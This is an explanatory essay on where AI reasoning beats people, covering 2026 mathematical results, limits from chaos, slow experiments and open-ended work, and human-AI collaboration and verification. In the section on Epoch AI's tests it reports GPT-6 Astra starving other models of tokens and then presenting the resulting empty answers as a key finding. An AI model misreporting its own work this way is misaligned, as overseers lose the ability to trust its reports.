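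It is even harder to find out how much work people had done on each problem, though there is good testimony for some. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports on Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of functions related to the zeta function that would have made prime numbers behave very strangely. OpenAI's model proved that they do not exist. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, said that he and others had spent decades trying to prove this. He added that many number theorists of his generation had found the more famous Riemann hypothesis too daunting to attempt, so it may have received less direct work than people assume.

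Researchers had also done a great deal of work on the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose a host wants to divide party guests between two rooms to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best possible division. Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better percentage unless P equals NP, and it has similar consequences for many other problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. OpenAI's October release included a proof, with a version in Lean.

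Most of the other problems have no such testimony, but we can roughly estimate how long the field would have taken to catch up. If mathematicians would have fully solved 2 per cent of the 4,000 problems each year without AI, the model's 234 full solutions would equal about three years of the whole field's work on that list. At half a per cent a year, they would equal about 12 years. Both rates are guesses, but in either case there was a solubility gap at the time of the release, and people would have closed part of it within a few decades.

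### Old methods and new ideas

One theory is that AI systems mainly search faster through combinations of known methods. The cycle double cover proof fits this theory, and the October result on the Riemann hypothesis partly fits it. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the October result introduces a new technique for filtering numbers but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined a proof of this result that did not also prove the full hypothesis. So a combination of known methods can evidently be very hard for people to find.

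Only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs. So the models were not simply trying examples until one worked.

Some results seem to contain more original ideas. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that for n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who credited the model with "original ingenious ideas". Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried to disprove the conjecture and failed.

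The model also avoided at least one obstacle that had stopped people for decades. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They wanted to prove the same for fractions, and the natural plan was to find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's 62-page proof does not use such a formula, though it relies on two other new results from the same release.

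Moshkovitz's reaction to the Unique Games proof suggests that a model can also find ideas that people would be unlikely to think of. She told Aaronson that the proof uses a bizarre new code, constructed recursively and unlike those experts had been studying, and called it "alien craziness". She still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

But a theorem whose first proof is long or strange may also have a simple proof. Within weeks of OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, mathematicians posted much simpler versions, one of them three pages long. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found a particularly elegant version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Experts had therefore missed a three-page proof for decades. People using AI found the shortest version, so it is hard to say how soon they would have found it on their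 own.

Experts had sometimes expected the wrong answer. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer with access to a suitable table of yes-or-no answers could efficiently carry out any quantum operation. OpenAI's model proved that it can, and Aaronson says most researchers had expected the opposite. An AI system that puts equal effort into proving and disproving a conjecture has an advantage over a field whose members mostly share the same guess, even if it is no better at finding proofs.

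### The other 91 per cent

The model reported no progress on more than 3,600 of the October problems. These failures do not show that the problems were beyond AI systems in general, because most attempts used one prompt and a few hours of computing. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight different problems across both, so a single attempt can miss problems that even the same model could solve.

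The October release did not include a solution to the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2009 that if a low-degree formula takes many yes-or-no inputs, gives a result between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, then at least one input has a substantial influence on the result. If true, this implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on a certain class of yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's model had apparently not solved it, since the company had surely tried.

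In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says the company used its own software with an internal Claude model to show that some input always has an influence of at least about 1/d^6. He does not know how much the software contributed. Human experts had already understood the proof and written an exposition of it. He thought people would very likely have proved the conjecture with some more years of work, so the AI's lead on this problem would be a matter of years.

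The Riemann hypothesis, the invariant subspace problem and the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture were also missing from the October release, and AI systems had solved all three by early December. The 91 per cent figure therefore describes one model with a small budget at one moment, and it was soon out of date. It does show that this model could not solve every well-posed problem within a few hours. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof that P and NP differ was not far off.

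## Where does more reasoning power add little?

The statement of a mathematical problem contains everything a solver needs, and a computer can check a proof without waiting for events in the world. Most other work lacks these advantages. A better reasoner may gain little there because some facts are missing, experiments take a long time, good answers are hard to tell from bad ones, or the outcome depends on what many other people do.

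### Missing facts and growing errors

Reasoning can't always make up for missing information. To use a one-time pad, the sender of a secret message combines it with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that an eavesdropper then learns nothing except the message's length, because every message of that length fits the intercepted text under some key. A superintelligence that tried every key would only produce a list of all possible messages of that length. The proof assumes that people follow these rules, but Soviet officials reused some of their pads during the Second World War, which let American codebreakers read some of the messages.

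Weather forecasters know most of the facts, but only approximately. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simulation by typing in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. Within a couple of simulated months, the weather in the new run looked nothing like the weather in the original. Scientists call a system chaotic when tiny differences grow like this.

Suppose an error starts at size e, doubles every d days, and ruins the forecast when it reaches size E. The forecast then lasts

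d × log2(E/e) days

If forecast errors double every d = 1.5 days, a rough figure for large-scale weather, measurements 1,000 times more accurate extend the forecast by 1.5 × log2(1,000), or about 15 days. Likewise, if a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a reasoner that is 1,000 times faster can raise n by about ten in the same time.

In the real atmosphere the gain is probably smaller, because errors in small disturbances grow faster. An error in a thunderstorm can double in about an hour. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could put an absolute limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Suppose an error takes five days to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half their size, and each earlier doubling in size takes 0.63 times as long as the one after it, a ratio from the standard theory of turbulence. The total time is 5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + ...), which never exceeds 13.5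 days, however small the scale at which the error starts. If instruments already captured patterns a thousandth the size of the largest systems, capturing patterns a thousand times smaller still would extend the forecast by only about three hours.

In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used simulations to estimate that day-to-day weather outside the tropics is predictable for about two weeks at most. Useful forecasts at the time reached about ten days. They found that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of their size would extend this by up to five days.

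AI has already closed part of that distance. Google DeepMind's GraphCast was trained on about four decades of weather records. In 2023 it beat the leading physics model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one machine, while the physics model needs a supercomputer. In June 2025 Google reported that a newer model predicted the positions of tropical cyclones five days ahead about as accurately as the European centre's physics model did three and a half days ahead. An improvement of that size had typically taken forecasters more than a decade.

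The efficiency gap between the AI and physics models is enormous, but the solubility gap is about a day and a half. That difference is very valuable to people in a cyclone's path, and it is roughly what the formula above would give for halving the starting errors.

The two-week limit is uncertain. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast to work backwards from the weather that occurred and find starting conditions that would have given better forecasts. These conditions cut GraphCast's average error ten days ahead by 86 per cent and kept its forecasts useful for more than 30 days. But when Vonich and Hakim gave the same conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, so much of the improvement probably came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws. Tobias Selz and George Craig also found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the rapid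 growth of very small errors. Experiments with such models may therefore make the weather look more predictable than it is.

### Waiting for results

In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, so designing it instantly would have saved only two days.

Much of the delay came from the main trial, which had about 30,000 volunteers. Moderna had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease, and the final analysis included 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. More reasoning power would not have made these infections happen sooner. Even so, the 11 months compared with a previous record of about four years for a new vaccine. Money, overlapping stages of testing and a high infection rate all shortened the wait.

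A better reasoner can also solve a problem with fewer experiments, but only down to some minimum. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 ingredients spoils a mixture, and each test takes a month. Testing the ingredients one at a time could take 999 tests, or 83 years, while testing half of the remaining candidates each time would take at most ten months. No reasoner could guarantee an answer after nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 2^9, or 512, ingredients.

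As AI speeds up the rest of research, experiments may account for more of the delay. The 637 scientists surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) said that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent of them and shrunk for about 25 per cent. This suggests that many scientists have more ideas than they can test, though it does not mean that science has slowed down, since a scientist with more ideas can test the most promising ones first.

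Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey of scientists in which about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Hall notes that the survey used online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

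Even so, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports a survey conducted for OpenAI in which 98 per cent of scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents were academics on a special ChatGPT plan, so they probably liked AI more than most scientists do.

Robots could remove some of the waiting. James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that automated laboratories can mostly do some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Animal work may be getting easier to automate. *AI agent closes the lab loop with a gene therapy* (Linford, 2026) describes a Claude agent that chose a gene therapy from 19 candidates, injected it into the brain of an epileptic mouse, and stopped itself when the equipment had an error. A robot like this can work all night, but it can't make the therapy act or the mouse age any faster.

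The rules for testing drugs could also change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain that people often stop at the observation that clinical trials take years. They would rather ask whether simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. If a drug takes ten years to develop and seven of those are spent on trials, making everything else instantaneous would make development only 1.4 times as fast. Halving the length of the trials as well would make it 2.9 times as fast.

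### Work without an answer key

AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This works best when a computer can grade millions of attempts, for example by running tests on a program or checking a proof in Lean. Grading millions of business plans or research proposals is much harder.

The lack of a reliable grade is also a problem after training, because extra attempts help only if someone can recognise a good one. If one attempt in ten is good, someone who generates 20 attempts and picks one at random still has only a 10 per cent chance of picking a good one.

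METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, still finds exponential progress on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". In their experiment, AI agents did research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems produced hundreds of publishable results in 2026. A mathematician can give an AI system a precise question, but much of the work in other research is deciding what to ask and whether the results mean anything.

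Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October met 65 per cent of the requirements an employee would have to meet. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An able person could also set the token limit too low, but would probably look at the empty answers before writing them up.

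Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to improve by trying many times and choosing the best result.

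A score of 82 per cent is still a failure by Epoch AI's standard, because someone has to find and fix the remaining mistakes. But the tasks come from one organisation, and its staff set the standard.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work on a real freelance project with what a paid professional delivered, and count how often the agent's is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, with better software around the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

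That last score is closer to human level than it may seem. If the evaluators compared two pieces of work directly, a second professional of equal skill would do at least as well as the first about half the time, or somewhat more often if there were ties. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months also makes it hard to argue that AI cannot learn work that has no answer key. The gap between performance on this work and on work that computers can grade could still be growing, if models are improving even faster on the second kind. Freelance projects are also easier to judge than a new research programme, because clients usually know what they want.

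Figures from inside AI companies suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do in everyday research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time in work at OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from METR's measurements. The extrapolated length is 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

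### Plans that depend on other people

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra computing power helps less the further ahead someone plans. A sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple rule does, but for a day next month, neither does much better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern for companies and countries, because many people interact in them and each person is hard to predict.

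They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An engineer's design can be judged on its own merits, whereas the results of a ten-year strategy are known only after ten years. This delay also makes strategy hard to learn by reinforcement. If each step of a plan has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 will get through 50 steps and earn any reward.

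Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership, citing tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. Those who later became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing speed were the key, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores.

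These figures are weak evidence about AI. Medical schools select students by their grades, which would raise doctors' scores whatever the job requires. Chief executives' average score rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, so ability may matter more in bigger jobs. The army tests also covered only people, none of whom could read a company's entire correspondence in a few hours, as an AI system might.

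One reader replied that an AI would need only one long-range plan with a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. Another pointed out that scientists also pursue long-term goals. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture long before Perelman completed the proof.

A planner can also do well without predicting very far ahead. In the early 1980s NASA engineers redirected the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet, although it had little fuel. They sent it past the Moon several times, on paths where a tiny push made a large difference later. Chaos made the route sensitive to errors, but it also made the spacecraft easier to steer, because the engineers could measure its position and correct its course. Politicians and executives get less precise measurements, but they can revise their plans too.

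Forecasting contests give a more direct comparison of people and machines. They often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)^2

No forecaster can reduce the first term without more information. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, that term is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22, so perfect reasoning would improve the score by less than 5 per cent. But a small improvement in the score can be worth a lot of money. If a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar when the event happens, someone who knows that the chance is 70 per cent makes an average profit of 17 per cent.

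In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better. GPT-4.5, the best AI model it had tested, scored 0.101. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, give or take a year or so. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic had already come eighth in a forecasting contest with more than 500 entrants. All these results predate the models of 2026.

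Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable. Matching superforecasters would be consistent with that prediction, but a large and lasting lead over them would refute it. However, how much error is unavoidable depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster working from polls might give a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning, while one with much better data on who will vote might give 90 per cent.

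### Is human thinking close to the limit?

On his blog Noahpinion in 2026, the economist Noah Smith was struck by how little daily life had changed even though AI was solving famous mathematical problems. One possible reason is that institutions adapt slowly. Another, which Smith considers possible but not established, is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks of intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into useful results. Chollet compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, since a ball that is already nearly spherical can't get much rounder. Smith's own example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when choosing a place for lunch. An AI might never be much better than a thoughtful friend at recommending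 restaurants.

The lunch example is convincing because there is little room for improvement, as there was for Marion Tinsley in checkers. The claim that people are close to the limit in every kind of thinking is less plausible. Before 2026, someone might have said that the best mathematicians were close to the limit in their field.

Smith also thinks AI could bring huge gains even if it never becomes much more intelligent than people. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. No single employee could explain how, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. An AI with sensors throughout a factory might learn such tricks quickly. It might also discover what Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but reliable enough to use. His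 example is human language, which AI learned to use without anyone discovering simple laws behind it.

If economics or turbulence has cloud laws, some error that now looks unavoidable comes only from the limits of human thinking. GraphCast is encouraging because it found useful patterns that the physics models had missed, but chaos still limits every forecaster working from the same measurements. Time is also a limit, since a study that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner. People can ease such limits with better instruments or a quicker way to measure the result, but not by thinking harder about the data they already have.

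The limits on judgement have been moving much faster. Narayanan accepts that AI agents may soon overcome their weaknesses in creativity and judgement, but he expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will do the work between tasks that is too hard to specify. Genewein and colleagues point out that such bottlenecks would increase the pressure to automate the work that causes them. Epoch AI has already dropped the task of making basic charts from its tests, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

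## Does the gap remain when people have computers, AI help and time?

In many comparisons between people and AI systems, the people work without things they would normally use, such as reference books, colleagues or an AI system of their own. Access to these usually narrows the gap, though sometimes only slightly. People can also come to understand a solution they could not have found, which closes the gap on that problem afterwards.

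### Physicians with textbooks and chatbots

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study that gave simulated medical cases to physicians and to Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts. It chooses questions about the patient's history, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses after each result.

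EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 22 per cent from memory and 36 per cent with textbooks and online references. The references therefore closed 14 points of the 61-point gap, perhaps because a textbook is most useful to a physician who already suspects the right disease. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

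The physicians were generalists working alone. A hospital would send most patients with such puzzling symptoms to specialists, so the gap between the AI and a whole hospital is probably smaller. The study also did not test whether real patients would do better with the AI.

The physicians' references did not make up for the lack of a good AI model. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 scored 78.6 per cent on its own, with tests that would have cost $7,850. A physician who copied o3's answers would have done about as well. MAI-DxO scored 79.9 per cent with $2,397 worth of tests, so at that setting Microsoft's software mainly saved money.

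Physicians who can consult a chatbot don't necessarily do as well as the chatbot alone. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only conventional references had 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the group with only conventional references. The physicians with GPT-4 could get better answers from it but did not know when to prefer them to their own.

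The same thing happens outside medicine. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

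### Ten thousand experts with old computers

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the diagnosis study, but beating individual generalists at diagnosis falls far short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it. Their definition requires beating tens of thousands of experts, as many as in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, who have ten years and 2010 technology.

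A superintelligent system would also have to finish in a tenth of the time or less. If the human side had 20,000 experts, the system would have to do better in one year than they could in ten, which is 200,000 years of combined work. It would have to do this on virtually every kind of task, which rules out AlphaFold and AlphaGo.

The date is needed because tools keep making people more capable. With no limit on tools, people could in theory match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. A team restricted to 2010 technology would have fast computers and the internet, but not modern language models or the proof assistant Lean, which dates from 2013.

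Nobody can measure this gap directly, because nobody has ever assigned 20,000 mathematicians to one problem. A well-known open problem may have had a few dozen people working seriously on it at any one time. The AI systems that solved such problems in 2026 did better than those people, but we don't know what a coordinated team hundreds of times larger would have achieved.

Genewein and colleagues also consider another definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes almost no difference to its performance. They expect this definition to be harder to meet, perhaps much harder, because people may be able to use AI to greatly extend their own abilities. They prefer the first definition, partly because the second could suggest that people had become obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to the thinking, they would still be needed to direct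 the system towards results they found worthwhile.

### What people add to a chess engine

Chess is probably the best-documented case of people's contribution shrinking to almost nothing. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer during the games. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

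In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their win to how they managed the engines, choosing which positions to analyze for longer and comparing the results. Engines at the time had well-known weaknesses, such as poor play in blocked positions, and a person who knew them could often tell when to ignore the engine's move.

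If wrongly overruling a chess engine does about as much harm as wrongly accepting its move, overruling it helps only when the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. As engines improved, cases where overruling helped became rare and hard to recognise. In 2017 an engine playing alone won a large freestyle tournament. People could therefore improve on engines' play for about 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

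Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use engines. By the early 2020s, nearly all games at the highest level were draws. This could mean that people add nothing, or that engines already play too well for people to improve on their moves. Either way, a skilled person with a good engine has hardly any advantage over someone who plays whatever the engine recommends.

Mathematics may still be at an earlier stage. But we can't tell how much Levent Alpöge and Ben Green added to the proofs they found with AI, because nobody has reported how the same models perform on those tasks without an expert.

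### Finding a solution and checking it

A person who could never find a solution may still be able to check it. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, with ten reasonable choices at each step. There are 10^1,000 sequences of choices, but checking the finished proof means checking only 1,000 steps. Finding the proof takes the skill to avoid nearly all the bad choices, which the checker doesn't need.

Claims that something does not exist are harder to check. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied ways to colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a^2 + b^2 = c^2 all have the same colour. They found a colouring that works up to 7,824, which a simple program can confirm almost immediately, and proved that none works up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes, or about 100 billion pages of text. A computer can check it, but a person reading a page a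 minute without a break would need about 190,000 years.

An answer can sometimes be checked without a written proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by asking a series of random questions. If the answer is false, the replies will almost certainly fail a test. One such problem is deciding which player wins from a given position in Hex on a board of any size. But whoever answers the questions must do an enormous calculation, so the method doesn't make the problem easier to solve.

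Outside mathematics and programming, checking an answer can take more work than producing it. Someone has to run a trial to find out whether a new drug works. Microsoft could score its simulated diagnoses quickly only because doctors had already worked out what was wrong with those patients.

An answer can also be easy for a computer to check but practically impossible for a person. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has only three legal moves at each of the 11 replies before mate, a complete check has to cover 3^11, or 177,147, variations. Most good moves do not force checkmate, so this kind of proof is unavailable for them, and the main reason to trust them is that the engine keeps winning.

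### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean certifies that a theorem, exactly as written in Lean's language, follows from a short list of basic assumptions. A small core program checks every step, so the check is equally reliable whether the proof came from a careful professor or an AI system that is usually wrong. Anyone can have Lean list the assumptions a proof uses. Normally these are at most three standard ones, and any others are a warning that the author may have assumed part of the conclusion.

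A bug in the core program could let a false proof through. Checkers that other people have written independently make this much less likely.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean also defines 1/0 as 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can prove a different theorem from the one in the paper. Impossible conditions can also cause mistakes. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 ends in 7" is a valid theorem because there are no such primes.

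People therefore still have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This can be quick, but takes much longer when the theorem uses new and complicated definitions. They don't have to read the proof, so even if a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to millions of lines, its length would pose no special difficulty for someone who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true.

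A Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct, since the paper may include claims the proof does not cover or use a different argument. Lean can also accept a proof without anyone understanding why the theorem is true.

### Reading the proofs afterwards

In October 2026 mathematicians suddenly had a large number of checked results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by any human yet.

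Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked on the conjecture, read the paper that first evening and found it "impossible to read it without AI help". Some of the citations were irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why it could do so despite known theorems that rule out certain approaches.

At one point she needed two properties of a test in the proof: how often it accepts correct solutions, and how rarely it accepts anything when no good solution exists. OpenAI's Astra gave her both by combining claims from across the paper. An expert with AI help could therefore begin to understand the proof within hours. But much of her difficulty came from bad writing, which is easier to overcome than an idea too complicated for people to grasp.

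The proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist became readable much faster than one might have expected given its authorship. Quanta Magazine describes an emerging competition to find the shortest and simplest version. Terence Tao posted a sketch of the argument on 19 October, 13 days after OpenAI's release. Several people also used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to simplify Green's version further.

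Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, wrote the three-page version. He said he had been trying to use more elementary methods, not to shorten the proof, and it became shorter as a result. Elementary methods matter for understanding because a short proof that relies on advanced theorems may be readable only by the few people who know those theorems.

Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who assembled another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI system to explain the new ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks again when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author about a paper. An AI system can also answer every reader's questions, which few human authors have time to do.

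Other experts simplified the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis within days. So in several cases, people who had failed for decades to find a proof understood one within weeks of seeing it. These may be the easier cases, since a proof that nobody manages to simplify attracts less attention.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can learn something from an AI system even though nobody has put it into words. AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that distinguished the sequences of moves AlphaZero chose from the ones it rejected.

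The researchers kept a pattern only if it was new, meaning more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and teachable. They counted a pattern as teachable if training on examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in fresh positions. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each pattern and used them as puzzles for four grandmasters.

In the experiment, the grandmasters first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same patterns. Their score was the share of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move.

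| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their average rose from 24 to 46 per cent. But the test was small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for three players and 16 for the other, which would make the fourth grandmaster's gain a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task or learning to expect surprising moves. The grandmasters also failed to learn at least one of the concepts.

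Evidence from Go covers far more players. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and three colleagues, including Griffiths, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after Go programs became superhuman in 2016. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before. Some of the improvement probably came from professionals memorising openings that programs recommended.

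In both games the explanations helped people with new positions as well as the ones they had studied, but did not bring people up to the machines' level. The grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half the puzzles, and ten years after AlphaGo, the world's best Go player needed a two-stone head start to win a match against KataGo.

### Solutions that nobody may understand

Yampolskiy argues that some gaps in understanding will be permanent. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can fully understand any completely accurate explanation of it. He expects advanced AI systems to make decisions of both kinds.

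His simplest example is a network that approves or rejects mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. Listing all 100 facts and every weight would be accurate but useless to the applicant. Mentioning only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the result.

Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He argues that, in the same way, some decisions have no accurate explanation simpler than the whole system that made them.

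The theorem is correct, and most strings are nearly impossible to compress. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten or more digits. People can still compress the files they care about because those files contain patterns, which random strings lack. A good decision about a mortgage or a chess position also depends on patterns in the world. The counting argument proves that some possible decisions have no short explanation, but it doesn't show whether useful decisions often lack one.

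Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof. If explanations are like proofs, some decisions might have no explanation. But a machine cannot prove those statements either, so the theorem creates no gap between machines and people. When a program reaches a decision by calculation, the calculation is also an accurate account of that decision, even if nobody can follow it.

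His argument from memory is more convincing. By his figure, people can keep about seven items in mind, while a machine might handle a trillion. If an argument depends on thousands of facts at once and can't be divided into parts, a person with unlimited paper may be able to check every step without seeing why it works. The 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers could be an example, since nobody has found a simple reason why 7,825 is the limit.

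Other arguments that are too long for one person do divide into parts, so a group of researchers can together understand what none of them could alone. The first proof of the classification of finite simple groups, roughly a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is more than 10,000 pages long and was written by about 100 mathematicians. Probably nobody has read all of it, but specialists understand the sections and how they fit together.

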